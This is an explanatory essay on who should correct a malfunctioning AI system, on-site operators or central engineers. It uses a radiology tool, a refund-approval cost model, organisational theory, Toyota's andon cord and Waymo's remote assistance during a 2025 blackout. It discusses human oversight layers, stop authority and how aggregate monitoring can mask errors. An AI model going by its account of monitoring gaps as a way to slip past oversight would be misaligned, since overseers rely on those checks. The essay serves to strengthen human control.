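# Who should correct a misbehaving AI system: frontline operators acting on the spot, or central technical teams

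## What a frontline operator can do and what only engineers can do

The AI systems that sort scans in hospitals, place orders for trading firms and write code for software companies sometimes behave unexpectedly. Two groups can then step in. A *frontline operator*, such as a radiologist or a hotline call screener, uses or supervises the system where it acts but did not build it. A *central technical team* consists of the engineers who can inspect the system and change it for everyone. They may work for the system's *provider*, the organisation that developed it, or for its *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Every deployer has to decide how much its frontline operators may do on their own and what they should leave to the engineers.

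Here, "operator" has its older sense from control rooms and factory floors, meaning the person at the system while it runs. AI companies also use the word in a different sense. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses it for companies and individuals that access the models through a programming interface, typically to build products. They often do not watch the conversations in real time. Anthropic would usually call the person at the system a "user".

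### One morning in a radiology department

Suppose a hospital's radiologists use an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The tool marks suspect regions, gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage and moves high-scoring scans to the top of the reading list. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tool as a worked example. One morning, the hospital's tool flags scan after scan in which the radiologist on duty can find no blood.

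She has seen an anomaly, which *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response*, a study of how web engineers handle outages, defines as a discrepancy between what someone observes and what they expected. The expectation depends on the observer's picture of the system, so an anomaly may not be a fault. For instance, such tools are known to do worse on patients who have just had surgery, so a morning list full of these patients could produce the same run of false flags from a tool that is working as usual.

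The radiologist can act within minutes. She can *override* the tool on each scan, which means replacing or ignoring that single output, and write her report from the images. She can also use a *fallback*, a simpler or manual way of working while the system is off or limited. Here, that means hiding the tool's output and reading the scans in the order that the referring doctors' notes suggest. Switching the tool off for the whole department requires *stop authority*, which is permission to halt a system without asking anyone first. In the example that Gaube and colleagues give, a clinical lead can suspend the tool, but the reporting radiologist cannot.

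Her other route is *escalation*, passing the anomaly to people with more knowledge or authority. The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected kind of scan, informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor. Suppose the vendor's engineers discover that the scanner's manufacturer updated its image-processing software overnight and that the images now come out sharper. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulated an update like this and found a sudden, substantial shift in the balance between sensitivity (the share of diseased cases a tool catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it does not flag). The AI tool had not changed, and AI developers have little control over such updates. A radiologist would be unlikely to guess the cause from her reading desk.

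### Containment and repair

The radiologist's action was *containment*, which ended the harm without removing its cause. The engineers' job is *repair*, which removes the cause so that the fault does not recur. The engineers need at least a working theory of why the tool fails before they can repair it, but the radiologist can stop relying on it without one. Containment can even make repair harder, because a tool that is off produces no more failures to study. Unless someone has saved the morning's outputs, the engineers have little evidence to work from.

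*Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* describes two web outages, neither involving AI, that show the same gap among engineers. In one, a change to the backup routine had flooded the link between two data centres. The search and operations engineers saw slow responses everywhere but had limited access to the network data, and some of them blamed a caching service. A network engineer with fuller access found the overloaded link. The team contained the outage with a *rollback* (a return to an earlier version), using the old backup routine until it could design a better one. In the other case, intermittent errors disappeared after an engineer removed two traffic rules, although the team reached no firm agreement on why the rules had interacted. The first responders in that case had also lacked access to the relevant logs, and their technical skill did not make up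 for it.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) divides the work similarly for security incidents. Deployers disable affected applications, contain compromised connections and coordinate with the provider. Providers retrain models, roll them back to a known safe version, revoke access or restrict what an AI agent can do.

### The interventions in order of reach

The table below lists interventions in order from narrowest to widest effect. The entries describe the usual arrangement, but organisations differ.

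| Intervention | What it changes | Who normally has access | What that person has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One output | Frontline operator | The subject matter, such as anatomy |
| Pause | All outputs at one site or for one user | Frontline operator with stop authority, otherwise a supervisor | When the system is unsafe to rely on, and what depends on it |
| Fallback | How the work goes on meanwhile | Frontline operators and their managers | The manual method, in practice as well as on paper |
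| Change of setting or prompt | Future outputs at one site or in one product | Deployer's technical or specialist staff, sometimes only the provider | Which errors the change will add and which it will remove |
| Rollback | The version in use | Central technical team, often the provider's | Which earlier version was sound |
| Patch | The software around the model | Provider's engineers | The cause of the fault |
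| Retraining | The model itself | Provider's engineers | The training data, and how to test the result |

Overriding an AI system requires expertise in the task more than in the software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the people who oversee a running system are typically domain experts or staff trained to spot AI failures. It adds that, besides overriding the system, they can change its inputs or delegate the intervention to someone else. Repeating a scan in which the patient moved, for example, would change the input.

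The value of pausing a system depends on what operators can fall back on. In another example from Gaube and colleagues, air traffic controllers may disable a malfunctioning prediction tool, but the aircraft are still flying while they wait for a repair. The controllers then have to work out flight paths in their heads, which the tool had been doing for them. This skill fades without practice, so the fallback may be much weaker in the tool's fifth year than in its first.

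Access is least settled for the controls in the middle of the table, such as the flagging threshold. Many imaging tools score each scan and flag it when the score passes a threshold, so moving the threshold changes which scans are flagged without changing the model. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a retrospective study of three types of machine, setting a separate threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Even so, at least twice as many cases would have gone to the radiologists' consensus conference as under the existing screening programme.

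Who may make such a change depends on the product and the rules around it. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, expect every hospital to test a tool on its own data. They think threshold changes are sometimes permissible, depending on the model's specifications and the hospital's governance, but that retraining will almost always require the vendor and a regulatory review. For products built on language models, the nearest equivalent of a threshold is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. The business that built the product normally writes it. An employee who notices a bad instruction can usually report it but not edit it.

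A patch from the provider can also leave work for the deployer. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* tested two versions of a program that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The newer version detected the disease better, but it also gave higher scores in general. A clinic that installed it would have sent significantly more people for further tests unless someone there reset the threshold.

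### Single cases and aggregates

Frontline operators and engineers also see different evidence. The radiologist has one patient's images, history and earlier scans, so she can often tell that a particular flag is wrong, but she can't easily tell whether the tool has changed. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of scans on an ordinary day and 15% after the scanner update. If she reads 40 scans in a morning, the average number of false flags rises from two to six. But even if the tool hadn't changed, she would get six or more by chance on roughly one morning in seventy. In a department with ten such readers, that would happen to someone about every seven working days.

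An engineer with the override log for 2,000 scans from the same machine would expect 100 false flags and find about 300, which chance cannot plausibly explain. But if the update reached only one of ten equally busy scanners, the overall false-flag rate would rise from 5% to 6%, and an engineer whose dashboard showed only that rate might not notice the problem. Gaube and colleagues list this masking of clinically important errors, along with incomplete logs, among the ways aggregate monitoring can fail.

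Frontline operators and engineers need each other's information but often do not share it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected expert views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They report that developers of general-purpose models do not know how customers use the models unless a deployer tells them. They also describe uncertainty about how to respond to a warning, and one workshop participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

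### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues organise these roles into three layers, each with its own cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening.

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. In the radiology example the reporting radiologist does this continuously, by correcting or ignoring what the tool produces for a given patient.
- *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns across many cases. Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers review alert rates, overrides and incident reports, perhaps weekly or monthly, or sooner after an incident. They can restrict or suspend the tool, change the way people work with it, or have it recalibrated or retrained.
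- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to demand retraining, and a regulator can withdraw a product's certification.

One person can work in more than one layer. The radiologist who overrides a flag acts in the real-time layer, and when she reports the pattern, she gives the systemic layer evidence. The arrangement depends on this reporting. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's established theory of accidents, in which each level of an organisation sends control actions down and receives feedback from below. Accidents happen when safety constraints are missing or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late. A radiologist who overrides forty flags without reporting them protects forty patients, but the levels above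 her don't learn about the problem.

Gaube and colleagues set three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and the overseer has to interpret it correctly. Any of these could fail on the morning in question. Nobody may have told the radiologist about the scanner update, interruptions may keep her from noticing the run of false flags, or she may attribute the flags to the surgical patients. Intervention has two preconditions, capability and feasibility. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness to act and coordination with colleagues. Feasibility means that the action exists, fits the situation and has tolerable drawbacks. A radiologist with full authority to stop the tool still can't do so if the software has no off switch. The framework is conceptual, and Gaube and colleagues wrote the examples themselves,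 so it doesn't show how often real hospitals meet these conditions.

### Correcting a decision and correcting the process

The layers cover who acts. Whether the correction arrives in time for the case at hand is a separate question, for which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a useful taxonomy. It starts with a person's causal role. Someone "in the loop" works as a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. Someone "on the loop" works as a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can prevent or change its result.

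They then divide the second role by timing. *Synchronous* correction changes a decision before it takes effect. If a hospital holds each day's results for review until the evening, a correction made just before their release is still synchronous. *Asynchronous* correction comes after a decision takes effect and can improve only later decisions, for example through new parameters or retraining. *Anticipatory* correction sets limits in advance, as when a radiology committee restricts a tool to certain groups of patients. This may be the only kind available for very fast systems. No driver can veto an automatic emergency brake in time, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

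The radiologist holds both causal roles at once. No diagnosis leaves the department without her signature, so she can correct an error in the report before it reaches the patient. But the tool reorders the reading list without her. If a false flag pushes a patient with a real haemorrhage down the queue, overriding it later does not recover the lost time. Baum and Laux add that a person in this double role, who has to keep the process moving, may lose the critical distance that oversight requires and is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. They recommend an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer, and software that highlights disagreements between the operator's judgement and an outside benchmark, but concede that neither removes the tension.

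### Speed, error, training and responsibility

Four measures make it possible to compare acting on the spot with waiting for engineers.

*Speed* is how long it takes, from the first sign of trouble, to contain the problem and, measured separately, to repair it. In the radiology case, containment takes minutes. Repair has to wait for a report, an investigation and perhaps a new version. How much that wait matters depends on how much harm accumulates in the meantime.

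An operator can err by overriding a correct output, stopping a working system, or trusting a faulty one. Engineers can err by misdiagnosing the cause of a problem, and because their changes reach every user, their mistakes do too.

For the arrangement to work, each person needs *training* and regular practice. The radiologist needs to know the tool's typical failures and be able to work without it. The engineers need enough clinical knowledge to recognise which errors are dangerous.

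*Responsibility* concerns who must see the fix through and who is accountable if nobody does. Naming more people does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the job to the other. Awais and Rehman want hospitals to decide in advance who owns a model locally, who can pause it and how the hospital, the vendor and the clinicians share liability. In the case of the sharper images, that list would also include the scanner's manufacturer, which may not know that the AI tool exists.

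## How to weigh acting on the spot against waiting for specialists

Acting on the spot is usually faster, but waiting for engineers usually avoids mistakes. A small model comparing the harm from delay with the harm from mistakes can show which matters more in a given case.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI system to approve refunds, and the system starts approving claims that look bogus. The frontline operator, a customer-service supervisor, can tighten the approval rule herself, or leave the system running and call the central technical team.

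### A model with six numbers

The fault costs *h* dollars a minute. The supervisor can change the rule after *tL* minutes, but she gets it wrong with probability *eL*. The engineers need *tC* minutes and get it wrong with probability *eC*. A wrong fix costs *C* dollars whoever makes it, for instance because the shop then turns away honest customers. If the supervisor's fix fails, she calls the engineers, and the fault continues until they finish.

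Loss from acting = h·tL + eL × (C + h·tC + eC·C)

Loss from escalating = h·tC + eC·C

Both are averages over many such incidents. The bracket in the first line covers what follows a failed local fix: the damage it does, the engineers' full delay, and the small risk that they also err.

Suppose the supervisor needs 2 minutes and is wrong 20% of the time, while the engineers need 45 minutes and are wrong 5% of the time. A wrong fix costs $5,000, and if the supervisor's fix is wrong, the engineers still have to step in. If the bogus refunds cost $100 a minute, escalating costs an average of $4,500 + 0.05 × $5,000 = $4,750, and acting costs $200 + 0.2 × ($5,000 + $4,750) = $2,150. At $10 a minute, escalating costs $450 + $250 = $700, and acting costs $20 + 0.2 × ($5,000 + $700) = $1,160. The two options cost the same at about $23.50 a minute, and above that rate acting is cheaper.

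So the supervisor should sometimes act even though she is four times as likely as the engineers to get it wrong. At $100 a minute, acting is cheaper if she errs less than about 47% of the time. At $10 a minute, that limit falls to about 12%. Her 20% error rate is invented, but researchers have measured how often staff at a child-welfare hotline corrected the right scores.

### Stopping first

The supervisor's third option is to switch off automatic refunds and call the engineers at the same time. Switching them off takes her 1 minute and the engineers still need 45, so the system is off for 44 minutes, each of which costs the shop *s* dollars in lost service. If *s* is $15, this option costs *h* + 660 + 250 dollars.

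| Harm per minute | Act | Escalate and leave running | Stop and escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,160 | $700 | $920 |
| $20 | $1,270 | $1,150 | $930 |
| $100 | $2,150 | $4,750 | $1,010 |

With these numbers, stopping is cheaper than a local fix at every level of harm, because it needs no diagnosis and so avoids the one-in-five chance of a $5,000 mistake. Leaving the system running is cheapest only when the fault does less damage per minute than the stop would. A local fix can be the better choice when people can't do without the service. If each minute off cost $50, stopping would cost $2,550 at the higher rate of harm, and the supervisor would do better to change the rule herself.

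All this assumes that the fault is real, but the supervisor may only suspect one. If she thinks the probability of a fault is *p*, each minute of stopping saves p·h on average and costs s, so she should stop if p·h is greater than s. When h is $100 a minute, she should stop if she is more than 15% sure there is a fault. When h is $30, she needs to be more than 50% sure, and when it is $10, she should leave the system on even if she is certain.

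This rule doesn't depend on how long the engineers take to reply, because a longer wait increases the benefit of a justified stop and the harm of a mistaken one in the same proportion. That holds only if the system stays off until they reply. If the supervisor can check a few claims by hand and switch the system back on after ten minutes, a false alarm does less harm, so she can stop it on weaker evidence.

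### Where the model is too simple

In the model, a wrong fix costs the same whether the supervisor or an engineer makes it, but an engineer's mistake reaches more customers. If an engineer's mistake costs $50,000 and the supervisor's still costs $5,000, acting on the spot costs less than escalating at any rate of harm. At $10 a minute, for example, acting costs $1,610 and escalating costs $2,950. But a correct central repair also reaches more customers. If the same fault appears in 100 shops and each supervisor changes her own rule, an average of 20 fixes will be wrong, while one correct repair by the engineers fixes all 100 shops.

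The model counts time from when the supervisor notices the problem, although the fault may have been running for days. It also treats the engineers' 45 minutes as fixed, but the wait grows when many sites call at once, as it has for robotaxi fleets. And the formulas add up everyone's losses as if one person bore them all. If a supervisor's manager will blame her for lost sales, and she will never hear about the fraud she prevented, she has reason to leave the system on even when the formulas show that stopping it would reduce total losses.

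A steady rate of harm is a poor assumption for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, because one mistake can lead to the next. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that misreads a failing test, edits the wrong file and then reasons from the misleading result. The paper tests whether past incidents help predict new ones, using logs of coding agents and 950 runs of a benchmark with multi-step tasks. In both, statistical models that tracked recent incidents predicted failures better than otherwise similar models that did not. The coding evidence is thin because the sessions reserved for testing contained only 52 incidents.

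They then simulated a project that a supervisor can hand to an AI agent and take back, with costs for her time, for checking and for each handover. A policy trained to take account of recent incidents did better than leaving either the AI or the supervisor in charge throughout. The more strongly one incident led to others, the longer the supervisor kept control. In runs that began with the AI in charge, she had control 0.9% of the time when this effect was half its standard strength, 46.4% at standard strength and 73.6% at one and a half times that. When handovers cost more, the project tended to stay with whoever had it at the start.

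These results depend on Yan and colleagues' assumptions, including that human checking makes follow-on errors less likely and that the supervisor sees every incident at once. The simulation also has no emergency stop, so it is more useful for deciding how long a human should stay in charge than for deciding what they should do in the first minute.

Growing harm changes the answer in the refund example too. Suppose the fault starts at $10 a minute but doubles every 15 minutes. Escalating was the cheapest option at a steady $10 a minute, but now it is the most expensive, at about $1,765. Acting costs about $1,400, and stopping still costs about $920, because the supervisor halts the losses before they grow much.

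### Which problems an operator should learn to solve

The supervisor's 20% error rate is partly the shop's choice, since the shop decides how much to train her. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, asked how a firm should spread knowledge among its staff. In his model, production workers face problems, some common and some rare. Learning to solve a problem is costly. Workers can ask a specialist about problems they can't solve, but that takes up the specialist's time.

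It is best for workers to learn the common problems and pass the rare ones to specialists, which economists call management by exception. If workers learned the rare problems instead, they would put effort into learning and still need help most of the time. A worker should start with the most common problem and keep learning until the next one is so rare that learning it would take more effort than it would save the specialists.

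A little extra training can save a lot of specialist time. Suppose a specialist would need half a day to answer questions about every problem a worker meets in a day. If workers solve 80% of their problems themselves, each needs a tenth of a specialist's day, so one specialist can support ten workers. If they solve 90%, one specialist can support twenty.

Workers solve more problems themselves when technology makes knowledge easier to acquire, but fewer when it makes specialists easier to ask, because they have less reason to learn what someone else can quickly tell them. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, and ambassadors, who once decided on war and peace and now take instructions from home. By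 the same logic, a tool that shows a radiologist why it flagged a scan should give her more discretion, and a live link to the vendor's engineers should give her less.

Bloom and colleagues tested the idea on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 they asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from headquarters and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked how much say workers had in the pace of their work and the division of tasks. The researchers then matched the answers to records of each firm's software.

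Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that puts a company's data on orders, stock and finance into one system. They had less in firms with intranets, which make it easier to consult headquarters. Workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. They also had less autonomy in firms with intranets, but that result was not statistically significant.

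The effects were small. A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of firms with planning software was associated with an increase of about 0.04 standard deviations in plant managers' autonomy. Firms that already trusted their plant managers may have been more likely to buy the software. To check, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from the German headquarters of SAP, the leading vendor, since firms further away were less likely to have such software. They again found that the software increased autonomy, though with a wide margin of error.

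The survey covered routine business decisions in factories, which differ from a malfunctioning AI system in two ways. In Garicano's model, nothing gets worse while a worker waits for an answer, but in the refund example the wait is the main drawback of escalating. Workers in the model also know when a problem is beyond them, whereas a frontline operator may be wrongly sure that she recognises a fault, in which case she won't ask for help.

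*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to the hierarchy in Garicano's framework, as workers that do routine tasks or as specialists that advise on hard ones. An agent that can do both raises output most, but it mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people. An agent that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs.

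Ide and Talamàs find that when autonomous AI is only as capable as an ordinary worker, the best human specialists move to supporting the AI's work. The least knowledgeable workers then have to escalate their questions to people who know less than those specialists. In the refund model, this would mean a higher error rate for the central team or a longer wait. But Ide and Talamàs wrote about output and wages, and their AI agents fail when problems are too hard for them, not by drifting or confidently doing the wrong thing.

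### When nobody has the whole picture

Bloom and colleagues use a version of Garicano's model in which the specialist knows everything the worker knows and more, but that may be untrue during an accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around systems in which the people at the top and the people on the spot each lack something the other has.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* classifies systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, small failures in separate parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw. In a *tightly coupled* system, processes run fast and in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can reverse a bad decision a month later. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued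 that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four failures occurred together, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too, but someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what the others had missed.

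A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move quickly and only the top of the organisation can see the state of the whole system. But if the system is also complex, the operators on the spot need discretion, because only they can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at once. He found that risky systems tended to err towards central control, which designers and managers prefer.

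In the refund model, tight coupling would make a wrong local fix do more damage, because its effects spread. Complexity would raise the engineers' error rate, because they can't see what the supervisor sees. With both, neither acting nor escalating looks good. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, suggested changing the system itself by splitting it into units joined by monitored links, and accepting the loss of efficiency.

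### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Other researchers answered that some organisations are already centralised and decentralised at once. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on fieldwork in US air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. All three ran hazardous technology with far fewer failures than organisation theory would predict.

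On the Navy's aircraft carriers, the chain of command applies to everything, yet even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. Anyone who sees a problem is responsible for it until it is solved or someone who can solve it takes over. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick explained that this can work without chaos because central management trains everyone so thoroughly and so similarly that people on the spot respond to a crisis much as their superiors would want.

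Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, shifted attention from an organisation's structure to what its members notice and think about, which they called collective mindfulness. Weick and Sutcliffe later turned this into five maxims for managers, including watching for small signs of trouble, such as a pump that keeps failing, and learning from near misses. Another maxim warns managers against overriding the advice of subordinates who know more than they do (Understanding Society, *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

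In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue that the organisations in these studies are neither very complex nor tightly coupled, so their success doesn't refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately reduced the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere, yet carrier landings still have a relatively high accident rate.

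They also point out that the seaman's authority is narrow. He may abort a landing but not order one, and the conditions for aborting are fairly simple. They warn that in a tightly coupled system, people who act alone on whatever problem they see can cause an accident. They cite the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made decisions without knowing how these affected the others.

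This is a strong objection to letting operators attempt repairs, but a much weaker one to letting them stop the system. A pilot who aborts a landing usually just has to burn some fuel flying another circuit before trying again. A local repair, by contrast, changes the system for whoever uses it next. Letting operators stop the system but not repair it therefore gives an organisation part of what Perrow thought it could not have, because operators decide whether to continue and the central team decides what to change. This works only where stopping is safe, which it is not for a reactor that needs cooling or an aircraft in mid-flight.

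Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can limit the consequences of an accident without predicting its cause. A shipowner can install lifeboats without foreseeing every way the ship could sink.

### Toyota's andon cord

Toyota's factories separate the decision to stop the assembly line from the work of repair. A cord called the *andon* runs along the line. Toyota UK's *Andon* describes every worker as an expert in their own job, with permission to stop the line over anything that might threaten a vehicle's quality.

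In practice, pulling the cord rarely stops anything. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's own account of the procedure, and Lean Blog (2026) adds timings from *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, a manual by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. The steps are these:

1. A worker notices something wrong and pulls the cord.
2. An alarm sounds, a yellow light comes on and a signboard shows which station needs help.
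3. The line keeps moving until it reaches a fixed position, where each station has completed one full job. This gives the team leader perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to arrive.
4. If they solve the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
5. Otherwise, the line stops at the fixed position. It is only that segment of the line, as Lean Blog (2024) points out, because buffers between segments let the others carry on.
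6. When no calls are coming in, the team leader investigates the causes of earlier ones and changes the process so that they don't recur.

Pulling the cord alerts the team leader immediately and stops the line only if the leader hasn't settled the problem by the fixed position. The worker doesn't need to know the cause, or even be sure there is a problem, because a false alarm usually takes only a few seconds of the team leader's time. If team leaders settled nine pulls out of ten before the fixed position, the average pull would lose a tenth as much production as an immediate stop. In the refund model, this means a much lower s, so workers can pull the cord on much weaker suspicion. Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* describes pulling the cord at Toyota as an expected part of the job, under the motto "If in doubt, pull the cord!"

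Stopping at a fixed position also does less harm, because every station has just finished a job. Nobody leaves a bolt half tightened, and the stations are still in step when the line restarts. An AI agent that halts halfway through moving a company's files could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished, so its designers need to choose safe stopping points too.

The last step deals with causes, and it depends on how Toyota uses its team leaders' time. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that team leaders are not supposed to be making parts every second, because they have to be free to answer calls and to look into old ones when the line is quiet. If a company gave its team leaders a full production quota, workers could still pull the cord, but leaders would respond more slowly and make fewer repairs.

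Assembly lines are an easy case in some respects. Perrow counted them among the simple systems, in which a failure at one station doesn't interact unexpectedly with a failure at another. The worker and the team leader, who is only seconds away, can both look at the faulty part. But the engineers who can repair an AI system may work for another company in another time zone, and they may need days to find the cause. An operator who presses a stop button loses the system for that long, unless she has a good fallback or someone nearby who can tell a false alarm from a real fault. If pressing the button often loses her a day, she will probably learn to press it only when she is sure.

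## Robotaxis: remote assistants, emergency crews and fleet-wide updates

On a Toyota assembly line, the worker who notices a problem stands a few steps from the team leader who deals with it. With robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, the people doing those jobs may be on different continents. Waymo, a robotaxi company, develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service. Because it is both provider and deployer, its engineers can update every car without waiting for a customer to agree.

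### Who can do what at Waymo

The software drives the car at all times. In an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant, which Waymo (2024) likened to phoning a friend. The assistant answers or suggests a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds, and then takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

Waymo described the process in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating how robotaxi companies use remote staff. The letter, published by Markey's office, says the software usually resolves the problem before the remote assistant answers, and can reject the assistant's advice. In one example, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so they are unlikely to notice an anomaly unless the software has already requested help.

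Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (February 2026) that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A message between car and assistant typically takes 150 milliseconds each way for the American centres and 250 for the Philippine ones. Assistants have to pass a test for each type of request and requalify every six months. If they make a mistake, they lose their certification until they have retrained.

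The most experienced assistants form the Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and riders, and arrange towing. They also have a limited ability to move a car. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained team member can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. When Waymo wrote to Markey, nobody had used this tool outside training.

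Remote assistants can sometimes clear a lane just by advising the car. After a Waymo car hit a school pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Tesla also lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. It told Markey that this avoids waiting for a first responder or a field worker.

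Police officers and firefighters have to deal with any robotaxi in their way. Stopping one requires no authority, as activists showed in 2023 by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, but moving one is harder. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

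Waymo's engineers can change the software on every car. Its Field Safety Committee can restrict where the fleet drives or order an urgent update, and its Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. In a recall, Waymo formally notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and usually fixes the problem by installing new software itself.

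### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check out of caution early in its deployment, and that the check had worked in smaller outages.

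The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked, the assistants fell behind, and cars stood in traffic waiting for answers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, while the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The committee's wording is more plausible, because Fortune reported that Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so many probably stopped more than once.

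City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets.

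Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, including at least two that the city's first responders removed. The service resumed on Sunday afternoon. Two days later, Waymo announced a fleet-wide update that would give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

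Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the blackout an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and he thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. An early pause would have cost Waymo fares. It might also have put some passengers in more dangerous cars, since Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than for human drivers in the same areas. But city officials were already urging residents to stay off the streets, so a pause would have had unusually small drawbacks that night.

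### Why the assistants fell behind

A simple queue shows how a team that normally copes can fall behind within minutes. The *offered load* is the number of assistants that the incoming requests would keep busy:

Offered load = requests per minute × minutes per request

Waymo does not publish its request rates, so the rates here are assumptions. If 50 requests arrive each minute and each takes half a minute, 25 assistants can just about keep up. If a blackout raises the rate to 300 a minute, it would take 150 assistants. With fewer, the backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts.

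Suppose all 70 assistants are available to San Francisco, although they also serve other cities. They can answer 140 requests a minute, so if 300 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 160 a minute. After three minutes, 480 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait almost three and a half minutes. The backlog eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then much of the fleet is stopped in traffic.

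These waits are far longer than the transmission delays for which Markey's office criticised Waymo. Messages take 250 milliseconds to reach the Philippines, compared with 150 within the United States. A three-minute queue lasts 720 times as long as the delay to the Philippines, and basing all the remote assistants in Michigan would not shorten the queue.

Longer conversations can also overload the team. If confusing scenes triple the time per request to a minute and a half, even the ordinary 50 requests a minute need 75 assistants. During a blackout, the number of requests and the time each one takes may rise together, since a junction full of stationary cars is harder to assess than an empty one.

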